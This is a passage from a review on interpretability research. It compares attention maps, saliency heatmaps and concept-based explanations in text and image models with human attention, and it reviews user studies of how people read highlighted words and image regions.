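Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated the removal test with five kinds of network, including the transformer BERT, and deleted the word itself from the text. Deleting the word with the highest attention weight changed the label in 8.4% of cases on average with one type of attention and 5.4% with another. Choosing the word by weight multiplied by gradient raised these figures to 11.7% and 8.2%. Even with BERT, the weights came from an extra attention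 layer added on top, not from the model's own layers.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model's attention weights when it was told not to use a certain word, which it sometimes used anyway. Among the prompts that produced most of the failures, the words "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or not, and the forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. A person comparing displays of these weights could not have told which one belonged to a failure. The figures are averages over heads and layers, so a difference in a few heads might not show up in them.

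For images, the closest equivalent to Serrano and Smith's test is the experiment in which Kang and colleagues (2025) blocked the sink patches, and its results gave similar reason for caution. Chung and colleagues' medical comparison (2025) had better results for attention maps, though it too favoured methods built for transformers. For both images and text, then, attention weights carry some information about what the model used, and methods that also account for gradients or the rest of the network usually provide more.

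### How researchers record human attention

Agreement with people is a separate question, and measuring it requires a map of where people look or which areas they consider important. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) review ways to make such maps for images in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. Eye tracking records where people look while they classify a picture, and researchers add up the fixations, often giving longer ones more weight. In other studies, participants outline the relevant area or rank ready-made segments by importance. In ClickMe, an online game, players mark the parts of a picture most helpful for recognising the object.

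In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das and colleagues (2016) gave participants blurred pictures and questions about them. Participants sharpened the regions they needed by rubbing over them with the mouse. In a pilot with three versions of the task, other people answered best when they saw the regions sharpened by participants who had seen only the blurred picture but knew the answer.

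Eye tracking can mislead because people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at faces, whatever the task. They also look at places where an object might have been but was not, and they can recognise many scenes without moving their eyes. Drawing avoids these problems, but people may outline whatever defines the object rather than what they used to recognise it.

Dark areas also mean different things on human and machine maps. A dark corner on a human map is one the person never looked at and saw only vaguely, but a convolutional network processes the whole picture, so a dark corner on its heatmap means only that the corner did not contribute to the decision.

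For text, the human standard usually consists of words that people have marked. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite a study by Sen and colleagues (2020) that correlated attention weights with handmade word heatmaps. Jain and Wallace mention an earlier comparison by Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), which found a relatively strong correlation where people agreed about the explanation. This makes sense, since a model can hardly match people's explanations when those explanations differ. But Chrysostomou and Aletras warn that such studies do not test faithfulness.

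### How well the maps agree

Das and colleagues shrank the human and machine maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells by brightness and correlated the two rankings. The attention maps of two question-answering models correlated positively with the human maps, but less strongly than the maps from a program that predicts where people look in a picture when they have no particular task. That program used neither the question nor the models.

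Much of the competitor's advantage came from favouring the centre of the picture. A made-up map that was brightest in the middle had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps and 0.877 with the competitor's. When Das and colleagues removed the human maps that correlated positively with this made-up map, one of the question-answering models overtook the competitor. Without this control, a researcher could easily mistake a match caused by photographers putting the subject in the middle for human-like attention.

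Training can make a network's attention maps more like people's. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) reports that maps from a convolutional network with added attention layers explained 63% of the variation in ClickMe maps, relative to how well people agree with one another. Training the network on the ClickMe maps themselves raised this to 88% and made the network more accurate.

With a vision transformer, the result depended on the kind of map. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared an ordinary vision transformer with one trained to agree with people. The training changed the gradient-based maps considerably but had little effect on the attention rollout maps, whose correlation with ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the trained one. For comparison, *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives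 the agreement between people as 0.66.

According to the study's interpretation, the training changed how the model combines visual information into a decision rather than where it attends. If so, someone who looked only at rollout maps would have missed the change. This is plausible because rollout uses only the attention weights. However, the gradient maps had an advantage if the training worked on them directly, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

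*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of network with eye-tracking data: a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a Mamba model. Mamba is a newer design that processes image patches in sequence without attention. None of the networks was trained on gaze data. The vision transformer's maps came from a method that traces relevance back through the network, so the results do not apply directly to raw attention weights.

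On photographs of birds, the correlation with human gaze was 0.74 for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, 0.60 for the vision transformer and 0.13 for the Mamba model. On chest X-rays, it was 0.15, 0.16 and −0.01 respectively. Changing the explanation method mattered as much as changing the network. Replacing Grad-CAM with ScoreCAM, another heatmap method, raised the same convolutional network's correlation on the X-rays from 0.15 to 0.35.

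The choice of measure can reverse the result. Stefani and colleagues trained the vision transformer on X-rays twice, once in full and once with most of it frozen as it was after training on ordinary photographs. Freezing raised the score on one measure from 0.48 to 0.65, which they describe as a notable improvement. This measure compares how the two maps spread their total brightness over the picture. But the correlation between the maps fell from 0.16 to −0.04, and the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. A map that spreads its brightness almost evenly can score well on the first measure when the gaze is also spread out, even if it doesn't single out anything that people looked at.

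*Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a gap between human and machine attention on three vision tasks, and suggested that the two may not align properly on complex tasks.

### The task changes the result

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues tested how much the match between human and model maps depends on how the human maps are collected. Twenty-five people sorted 60 pictures into six categories: lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. In one part of the experiment, an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In another, called gaze-pointing, they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas. In a third, they outlined the most relevant area. The researchers then measured the overlap between the strongest 5% of each human map and the strongest 5% of a Grad-CAM map, where 1 means identical areas.

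| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

For lighthouses, the same network's maps therefore agree fairly well with the areas people draw, but much less with where they look. Some of the disagreement arose because people also looked at boats near the lighthouses, which Grad-CAM did not highlight in typical seaside scenes. Grad-CAM also made mistakes, such as highlighting the lower part of the tower when people focused on the more distinctive top, and missing a lighthouse in the snow completely.

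For landscapes, the drawings and Grad-CAM overlapped about as much as two random selections would, which is 0.05 on average when each covers 5% of the image. But people's drawings also overlapped less with their spontaneous gaze for landscapes (0.17) than for objects (0.57). Some participants outlined all the sand in a desert, while others outlined an arbitrary piece of it. We can infer little about the network from a low score when people don't agree on the right answer.

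The result also depended on the measure. When Müller and colleagues correlated the full maps instead of comparing the top 5%, drawings correlated with Grad-CAM at 0.55 for both landscapes and objects.

### People and networks classify each other's regions

Müller, Thoß and colleagues explain that a low overlap between a heatmap and the areas people think matter has at least three possible causes. The network may have used unsuitable areas, the heatmap may not show the areas it used, or people may be wrong about which areas matter. For *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues therefore hid most of each picture and showed only the segments that a map marked as important. People and a network then classified what was left.

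Some segments came from human gaze or drawings, and others from Grad-CAM or XRAI, a heatmap method that scores connected regions. People and the network largely agreed about the machine-made segments. Grad-CAM's segments were easy to classify for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, and XRAI's showed the opposite pattern. People and the network diverged on the human-made segments. The parts of an image that help a person recognise a scene evidently don't always help a network, so neither can replace the other in judging explanations.

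Müller and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people needed fewer segments of an image to recognise a scene when a network had ranked the segments than when other people had. The human rankers had started with the main object and left out the surroundings, which people also rely on. Rong and colleagues (2021) found that a network sorting similar bird species needed less of the picture when it was given the parts people had looked at.

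Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether maps picked out the areas that mattered to a network, and found that maps of human gaze did this better than four methods designed to explain that network. The gaze maps contained no information about the model, so they could not have been explanations of it. The network apparently relied on areas that people also look at, but the heatmaps from the four methods did not show this. So a map that looks wrong may come from a network that is working much as a person would expect.

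### Why looking right and being right come apart

A plausible map can be unfaithful because it can match human expectations without depending on the model. The made-up map with a bright centre partly matched them, and a program that outlined the main object in every photograph would probably match them better. If a model recognised huskies by the snow around them, such a program would still highlight the dog. Someone who took that convincing map as a sign that the model was right might then trust the model to recognise a husky indoors.

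A faithful map of that network would highlight the snow. The map would be correct and the fault would lie in what the network had learned, but many people would blame the heatmap because the dog is in plain view. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which networks for classifying skin diseases responded to the mere presence of fingers or lips.

A similar problem occurs in text but is harder to notice. When a network has already passed information from "waste" to "was", a high weight on "was" may accurately show where the model got the negative information. The reader sees only that "was" is darkly shaded, and will probably conclude that the model relied on an irrelevant word when it was in fact using information from "waste".

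## Why a highlighted word says more than a highlighted image region

Even when an explanation is faithful, meaning that the model used the highlighted part, a person still has to work out what information the model took from it. There are good reasons to expect this to be harder with an image than with text. Both displays show how much a patch or word mattered but not which of its properties mattered, so people have to infer that from the patch or word itself.

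Highlighted words help because people already know what they mean. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) argues that highlighting words such as "fantastic", "scary" and "exciting" lets readers easily understand why a model judged a text as it did. *Understanding the Effect of using Semantically Meaningful Tokens for Visual Representation Learning* (2024) points out that, unlike a word, a single image patch often has no meaning on its own, and people need to see its surroundings to know what it shows. A small square of brown fur could belong to a dog, a bear or a rug.

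A larger highlighted area is easier to recognise, but it contains a colour, a texture, a shape, an object and part of a scene, and a heatmap cannot separate them. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the difference between where a model looks and what it sees there. Its example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network classified as a shovel. The heatmap marked the areas that mattered but did not show why they suggested a shovel. By the argument so far, a highlighted word usually shows people both where the model looked and what it saw there, while a highlighted region shows only where it looked.

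### One picture and one sentence

In the photograph of a dog on a lawn, the map highlights the head and the model outputs "dog". The model could have used the shape of the ears, the texture or colour of the fur, the arrangement of the eyes and nose, a collar, or the grass behind the ears, which falls in the same patches. The same map fits all of these explanations, but they lead to different predictions about other images. A model that relies on the shape of the ears might recognise a dog in a line drawing, one that relies on fur might call a fur coat a dog, and one that relies on collars would miss dogs without them.

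In "The plot drags but the acting is superb", a highlight on "superb" can also be read in several ways. The model may treat the word as general praise or as praise for the acting. It may have learned only that "superb" is common in positive reviews, and not treat "excellent" the same way. Or it may give extra weight to whatever follows "but", where reviewers often put their verdict. Still, most readers would expect the output to change if "awful" replaced "superb", and they would probably be right under any of these readings. Uncertainty about why the word is highlighted therefore matters less for predicting the model's output than uncertainty about why the dog's head is.

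A map can even look the same when the model gives opposite answers. *Leveraging per Image-Token Consistency for Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) describes a model that classified each word of a caption as consistent or inconsistent with the picture. For one photograph, it classified "magnet" as consistent, and the map highlighted the magnet. When the researchers changed the word to "pet", the model classified it as inconsistent, and the map still highlighted the magnet. The location was reasonable both times, but a viewer could not have told from the maps that the model's answers differed.

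*Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples* (2018) found a similar difference between text and images. The study changed words in captions and computed which parts of the caption and the image made the two disagree. The model trained on such changes gave high scores to the changed words in the caption, but its scores in the image followed the change less closely when the word did not concern the main object. The paper attributes this to the image network, which had learned to classify main objects and neglect the rest, so this may be a weakness of that network rather than of images in general.

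### Words that don't explain themselves

The argument works best for words like "superb", but many tokens are not like that, and some are only fragments of words. In *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), the model splits "flamingos" into "flamin" and "gos". Developers can merge the pieces before display, so this is mostly a minor problem.

Highlighted function words are harder to interpret. *Vokenization* (2020) describes a system that matches each word of a text to a picture, but words such as "by", "and" and "the" have no obvious picture. In the image generator with the split flamingos, nouns tended to receive higher scores than articles and conjunctions, which suggests that highlights often fall on words people can interpret. But a function word can still decide the outcome. If the model shaded "but" in the film review, readers would know the contrast mattered but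 not which side the model had favoured.

Negation causes a similar problem. In "The acting is not superb", dark shading on "superb" alone could mean that the model ignored "not", or that it combined the two words correctly and the display assigned the score to "superb". Shading scores each word separately and doesn't show how the model combined them, just as the map over the dog's head doesn't show how the model used the parts together.

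The meaning of other words depends on context. *Vokenization* uses a line by Yeats, "Down by the Salley Gardens", in which the system needed the surrounding words to determine what "down" meant. "Unpredictable" is positive when it describes a plot but negative when it describes a car's steering. Readers can usually work out the meaning because they see the whole sentence, but the shading doesn't show whether the model interpreted the word the same way.

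Even a word with a clear meaning may not explain much. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (2023) lists the tokens that several methods ranked as most important for a model that judged sentiment. For negative sentences, most of the tokens were negative terms, but the list also included a blank and "pokemon". Most readers know what "pokemon" refers to, but few could say why it should count against a film. They can see that the model picked up on the word, but have to guess what it had learned about it.

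The most serious objection is that tokens mix information, so "was" may carry the meaning of "waste", and the word people see is not necessarily the information the model used. Image patches mix too. In the image generators that *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) examines, each token's state is a sum of contributions from all earlier layers. But mixing probably weakens the case for text more, because text's advantage depends on the model using the word people see.

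### How much a few words tell people

*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people can learn from the words scored as most important to a model's prediction. The study used 100 film reviews and 100 news items that the transformer BERT had classified correctly. Online workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-scoring words, with dots replacing the rest, and guessed the label. Five workers judged each display, and the text counted as recognised if the correct label got the most votes.

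The five words with the highest attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads, were enough for workers to classify 66 of the 100 reviews, compared with 25 for five random words. For the news items, which had four possible labels, the figures were 73 and 46. Since the model's labels were correct, workers who classified a text correctly had also predicted the model's output. People can therefore learn a good deal from a few attended words, at least about whether a review is positive or what a news item is about.

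Extra words sometimes made a review harder to classify. Workers recognised one review as negative from 5 or 10 words but not from 20 or more, perhaps because the added words included "well". Lu and colleagues call this a flip, and with the same attention weights it happened for 18 of the 100 reviews. They argue that flips are rare with pictures, because someone who recognises a cat from a few pixels will almost never fail to recognise it from more. They give an example of this but did not test it in the same experiment. Some of the text flips must also be noise, since one vote could decide a case. Their explanation is still plausible, because a single word can carry enough meaning to reverse how a whole text reads.

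In a second round, the workers judged reviews that BERT had misclassified. They chose the true label in 25 of 100 cases when shown ten attended words, and in 45 when shown ten random words. This is consistent with the attended words suggesting the model's wrong answer. But there was little or no difference with 5, 20 or 40 words, so the result is weak evidence that people can see from the words why a model went wrong.

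### The opposing view

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about words and patches. They argue that an explanation is meaningful only if different concepts correspond to different units. If unrelated concepts share a unit, people cannot tell which concept caused its high score.

Zhang and Wang think patches come close to meeting this condition in image models that don't do complex reasoning. Objects, parts and textures occupy compact areas of a picture that overlap little. A highlighted patch on a dog's ear might refer to the ear's shape, colour or texture, or to ears in general, but these readings are closely related and a person can list them. They call this "bounded interpretive ambiguity".

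They argue that tokens in language models don't meet the condition because each one plays many unrelated roles. Their example is the argument that Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, and therefore Socrates is mortal. A high score on "Socrates" might reflect the word itself, its role as a name, its use as a logical variable, its position as the subject of a premise, or its capital letter. These readings have little in common, unlike those of the dog's ear.

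Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Classifying sentiment depends mostly on what "superb" means, whereas following a proof depends on the role "Socrates" plays in it. Highlighted words therefore probably have less of an advantage for current chatbots, which reason, than the film review suggests. But a model that counts the dogs in a photograph or compares two of them would also use one patch in several roles, so a fair comparison should use equally demanding tasks for text and images.

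Similar readings of a highlighted region can also have very different consequences. For example, whether a model recognises a dog in a drawing may depend on whether it uses the shape of an ear or its texture. Zhang and Wang present their comparison as an intuition and did not test it on people. Their experiments concern the internal features of language models.

### Captions and pictures in the TCAV study

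*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that is often cited to support the view that heatmaps communicate little. The paper introduced TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as "stripes" matters to a network. To compare TCAV with saliency maps, the researchers needed networks for which they knew what had mattered.

Researchers printed a one-word caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They then trained four networks, each on a different proportion of wrong captions. At one extreme, the caption always matched the picture, and at the other, it was always a random word. To find out what a network relied on, they tested it on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had used the picture. For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption.

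Fifty online workers then judged saliency maps from the two networks at the extremes. Each worker saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, covering three classes and two gradient-based methods. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

The maps led workers to the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For cabs, workers who saw maps from the network with matching captions wrongly thought the caption mattered more. Those who saw maps from the network with random captions noticed no difference, although random words could not have helped that network classify anything. Whenever one of the two methods led workers to the right answer, the other did not. Workers were very confident in about the same share of their right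 answers as their wrong ones.

This is strong evidence against those saliency maps but only indirect evidence for the argument about words and regions. The caption was at the bottom of the photograph and the cab was elsewhere, so the workers mainly had to compare two places. They failed to identify which part of the image the network had used, which heatmaps are supposed to show. The maps may have misrepresented what the network used. They also came from gradients rather than attention weights, and no group of workers judged highlighted text for comparison.

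### Testing "where" and "what" separately

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested the two questions with separate tasks. They studied learned features, not attention weights. A learned feature is a pattern that a model has learned to represent internally, such as wheels or wet fur. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote the numbers for each patch as a combination of 38 items from a list of 3,840 or 7,680, depending on the model.

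The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned to predict labels that people had given to photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images for general use. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three features that contributed most to a model's classification, which gave 1,677 trials per model in the first task.

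For each feature, participants saw an artificial image designed to activate it strongly, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps of where it responded in those photographs. In the "where" task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the "what" task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Earlier studies used a multiple-choice task where participants picked which of two new photographs activated a feature. Colin and colleagues first checked that design by replacing the helpful example photographs with uninformative ones. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer, which they can't do in clicking or writing tasks.

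The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no brighter than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a pixel of average brightness. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a spot of average brightness therefore scores 0.5, which they treat as chance. If $p_\mu$ is 0.7, a click with a $p$ of 0.94 scores 0.9.

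The researchers measured how well each description fit the photographs, using a separate model that compares text with images, and how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. On the first measure, unrelated descriptions score about 0.19 and the best about 0.35. The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table gives each model's scores, with the "where" score multiplied by 100.

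| Model | Where | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of all four foundation models less well than those of ViT-B, which is about the same size. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though it ranked last on clicks and agreement and second to last on how well the descriptions fit. Confidence didn't match understanding among the workers in the TCAV study either, which suggests that people can't reliably tell when they have misread a visual explanation.

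Neither a model's accuracy nor the overlap between the regions it used and the regions people attend to predicted how well people understood its features. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can use the same regions as people and still represent their contents in a way people can't make sense of. This supports the distinction between "where" and "what" and is another reason not to treat a human-looking attention map as proof of human-like processing.

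The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's responses were. Features that responded in a small area were easier to locate and describe. Features of foundation models tended to spread over larger areas and mix local detail with the surrounding scene, which counts against Zhang and Wang's premise that visual concepts occupy compact regions, at least for such models. Because concentration predicted both how easily people located features and how easily they described them, the two questions are not independent. Across the six models, the "where" scores correlated with the two description measures at 0.84 and 0.82, although individual features could be easy to locate and hard to name, or the reverse.

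With only six models, these correlations are uncertain. The "where" ranking also depends somewhat on the heatmap used to score people's clicks. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with another heatmap method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The agreement measure has a weakness too, because people who call every feature "animal" will agree perfectly. *ConEx* (2026) describes a user study designed to catch this by also measuring whether people describe different concepts differently.

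The results do not directly measure how people understand attention maps. But the participants had nine photographs, nine heatmaps and an artificial image for every feature, whereas someone looking at an attention map usually has one photograph and one heatmap. That person is probably no better at telling what the model detected in the highlighted area.

### Adding the missing "what"

If people struggle with heatmaps because the "what" is missing, supplying it should help. TCAV does this by letting the user name the concept first. The user collects pictures of, say, stripes, and a simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal numbers for those pictures from its numbers for random ones. This gives a direction $v$ that stands for "more striped". For each picture $x$ of a zebra, the method computes

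$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's internal numbers for the picture and $\nabla h$ is the gradient of the "zebra" score with respect to them. A positive $S(x)$ means that a little more stripiness would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this is true, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9.

In the experiment with captions, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had relied on. Kim and colleagues made this comparison themselves and did not show the scores to the fifty workers. The result therefore supports TCAV's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether people would have understood the scores better than the maps.

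CRAFT finds the concepts automatically and also shows where they are. It cuts photographs of one class into crops, runs them through part of the network and collects the resulting numbers in a table $A$, with one row per crop. It then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones, neither of which may contain negative numbers:

$$A\approx UW^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a pattern that recurs across the crops, and $U$ gives the amount of each concept in each crop. For each concept, the user sees the crops that contain the most of it and a heatmap of where it appears in the photograph. For the astronaut, CRAFT produced two main concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people often wear ski pants when shovelling snow, which would explain the answer "shovel".

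Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a protocol that an earlier study had designed for ordinary heatmaps. Participants studied images with the model's outputs and the explanations, then predicted the outputs for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who studied without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The tasks were telling huskies from wolves with a biased model, classifying leaves that lay people find hard to tell apart, and telling red foxes from kit foxes. The comparison included ACE, an older method that groups pieces of images into concepts.

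| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary heatmap for each task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People who studied with the full version of CRAFT predicted about 94% of the outputs on huskies and wolves, compared with about 62% for people without explanations. Concepts alone were only slightly better than the best heatmap, but adding the maps brought a much larger gain, so people evidently benefited from having both. On leaves, CRAFT did only very slightly better than the best heatmap. ACE did worse than the best heatmap on all three tasks, so adding concepts does not guarantee improvement.

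On foxes, none of the explanations helped, and people with CRAFT did worse than people given no explanation. Fel reports a similar pattern for ordinary heatmaps, which revealed biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones. One possible reason CRAFT didn't help is that concepts are ambiguous too. People may learn from a set of crops that the model uses the ears without learning what about the ears separates the two foxes.

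The labels are also open to interpretation, because CRAFT provides only image crops and people have to name the concepts. In another test, participants saw five crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. People with machine learning expertise succeeded 70% of the time and lay people 61%, far above the 20% expected from guessing. Most concepts were therefore recognisable as groups, but lay people still often missed the odd one out.

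A name can also suggest more than the network has learned. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) presents a method that makes a separate heatmap for each concept. In one example, the researchers call a unit in the network "animal on branch". When they traced what activated it for one photograph of a bird, they found patterns for feathers, threads or fur together with horizontal structures. The unit might therefore also respond to a woollen scarf on a clothes line, which someone who knew only the name might not expect.

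*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a small survey in which sixteen people described two learned features and then predicted how strongly each would respond in different parts of new photographs. Most correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the actual responses at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average, and varied considerably from person to person. The seven people who recognised all or nearly all of the photographs without the feature had written more detailed descriptions than the rest. A correct one-word label may therefore be too vague for people to predict what a model will respond to.

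The same study compared people with a language model that did both tasks automatically. The procedure came from research on text, where the language model can read the tokens directly. For photographs, the researchers first had to divide each one into a 4-by-4 grid and have another model caption each square. The captions gave the language model text to read but left out visual detail, and most of the terms in the resulting explanations were generic.

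## How people read shading on words and on pictures

People have to judge how strong a highlight is before they can work out what it means. A developer turns each importance score into a colour, a brightness, a degree of blur, an outline or the length of a bar, and the viewer has to estimate the score from what they see. Viewers make systematic errors in these estimates with both text and images, though partly for different reasons.

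### Rating the importance of shaded words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews and told them that a model was judging the sentiment. Each word had a red background, and a more saturated red meant a higher importance score. The workers rated how important they thought one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings.

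Schuff and colleagues drew the scores at random instead of taking them from a model, with new scores for every worker, so that the words covered the whole range of reds evenly. They were studying how people read the display, not how well any particular method works, and they point out that a real model's reasoning might not make sense to people either. Random scores also help separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of its meaning. With a real sentiment model, "great" would often be dark red, and it would be hard to tell which of the two made people rate it highly.

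There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, so Schuff and colleagues could not simply count errors. They fitted a statistical model that explains each rating by adding up separate curves:

$$z=f_1(\text{saturation})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+u_{\text{person}}+u_{\text{sentence}}$$

The sum $z$ is the word's perceived importance, which a set of cut-off points converts into a rating from 1 to 7. The $u$ terms allow for people who give high ratings in general and for unusual sentences. The full model also includes combinations of factors. If people based their ratings only on the colour, every curve except $f_1$ would be flat.

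Saturation had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the colour. But ratings also varied with several other factors. They rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. The letters all had the same width, so a longer word had a larger red area, which probably explains the rise. The later fall is largely unexplained.

Words also received lower ratings in longer sentences, and when other words in the sentence were darker. One worker gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were a deeper red. Comparing words is reasonable with attention weights, which are shares of a total, but it means the same red can look more important in one sentence than in another.

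Ratings rose steadily over the 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people held back the highest ratings at first in case a more extreme example came along. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words than to nearly neutral words of the same colour. A word's frequency, position, capitalisation and grammatical role had no significant effect.

### Repeating the experiment

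Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. Word length, sentence length and practice again affected the ratings, but the darkness of the other words did not. The effect of practice levelled off about halfway through, and ratings rose with word length up to about 15 characters and did not fall for longer words. This time, position, capitalisation and grammatical role also affected the ratings, and words written entirely in capitals were rated highest.

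A third study used real importance scores from Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings, split equally among ordinary shading and two alternative displays. With ordinary shading, word length and the darkness of the other words again had significant effects, and so did word frequency. Sentence length, practice and sentiment did not. Each person saw only 50 sentences in each display, so a practice effect had less time to develop.

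In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran two more experiments on Wikipedia sentences, one with random scores and 64 participants, the other with Shapley values and 36 participants. Word length and practice affected the ratings in both. Word length is the best-established distortion because it appeared in all five experiments.

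They also found that the shading of a neighbouring word affects how important a word seems. With random scores, a dark "New" could make a moderately shaded "York" seem more important, because people read the two as a unit. When the two words did not form a phrase, a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. With Shapley values, by contrast, the word to the right within a phrase had the clearest influence. The finding that neighbours matter is therefore better supported than any rule about which neighbour matters.

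### Misreading the colour or disagreeing with the model

Word length probably distorts ratings through perception, because a long word has more red on it. The sentiment effect suggests that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them. Schuff and colleagues call this a substitution bias, and some of the workers' comments support it. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. But another followed the display rather than their own opinion, giving "best" a 2 because of its light colour despite thinking that the only word in a text ought to matter.

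The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for the length effect, since sentiment was significant in only one of the two studies that tested it. Full stops and commas are often attention sinks, so if substitution is real, a reader who discounts them will underestimate how much weight the model gave them, even when the display is accurate.

People bring their own judgement to images as well. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 76 people to predict which of two labels an image network would choose, without showing them a heatmap or any other explanation. They predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its wrong ones, apparently because they assumed it would classify the images as they did. The result shows what people assume before they look at a heatmap, but not how much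 that assumption affects what they see in it.

### Corrected colours and bars

If the errors are predictable, a developer could adjust the display to cancel them. Schuff and colleagues tried this, using the curves from their first study to predict how important each word would seem. They made words paler if people would probably overrate them and darker if they would probably underrate them, and repeated the adjustment until the predicted error was small. For the sentence "Great people!", this removed 94.9% of the predicted error.

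The results with people were less impressive. Ratings no longer changed with practice, but practice had no significant effect with ordinary shading in that study either, so this is weak evidence that the correction worked. Word length still distorted the ratings just as much, but in a different way. The corrected colours also raised ratings overall, especially for pale words.

The other alternative was a bar chart, which showed each word's score as a bar in a separate area. Long words no longer had more colour than short ones, and the top and bottom of the area marked the highest and lowest possible scores. The effect of word length almost disappeared, which is good evidence that it had been visual. Schuff and colleagues expected the fixed scale to stop people from judging each word relative to the others, but it did not, and most of the other distortions also remained.

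Bars would be difficult to use with images. A line of text has room above each word, but a photograph with 196 patches has no free space next to each one, and a viewer would have to match every bar to its patch. Patches are also all the same size, so none seems more important because of its size, as a long word does, but the size of the whole highlighted area still matters.

### Judging whether a heatmap fits an object

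Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how people judge the fit between a heatmap and an object. They used Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network, chosen to fit imperfectly. Ninety people did 60 trials each. In each trial, they saw a photograph with one object outlined and nine versions of the same map, which differed only in the display settings. They selected every version they thought captured the object well, or none.

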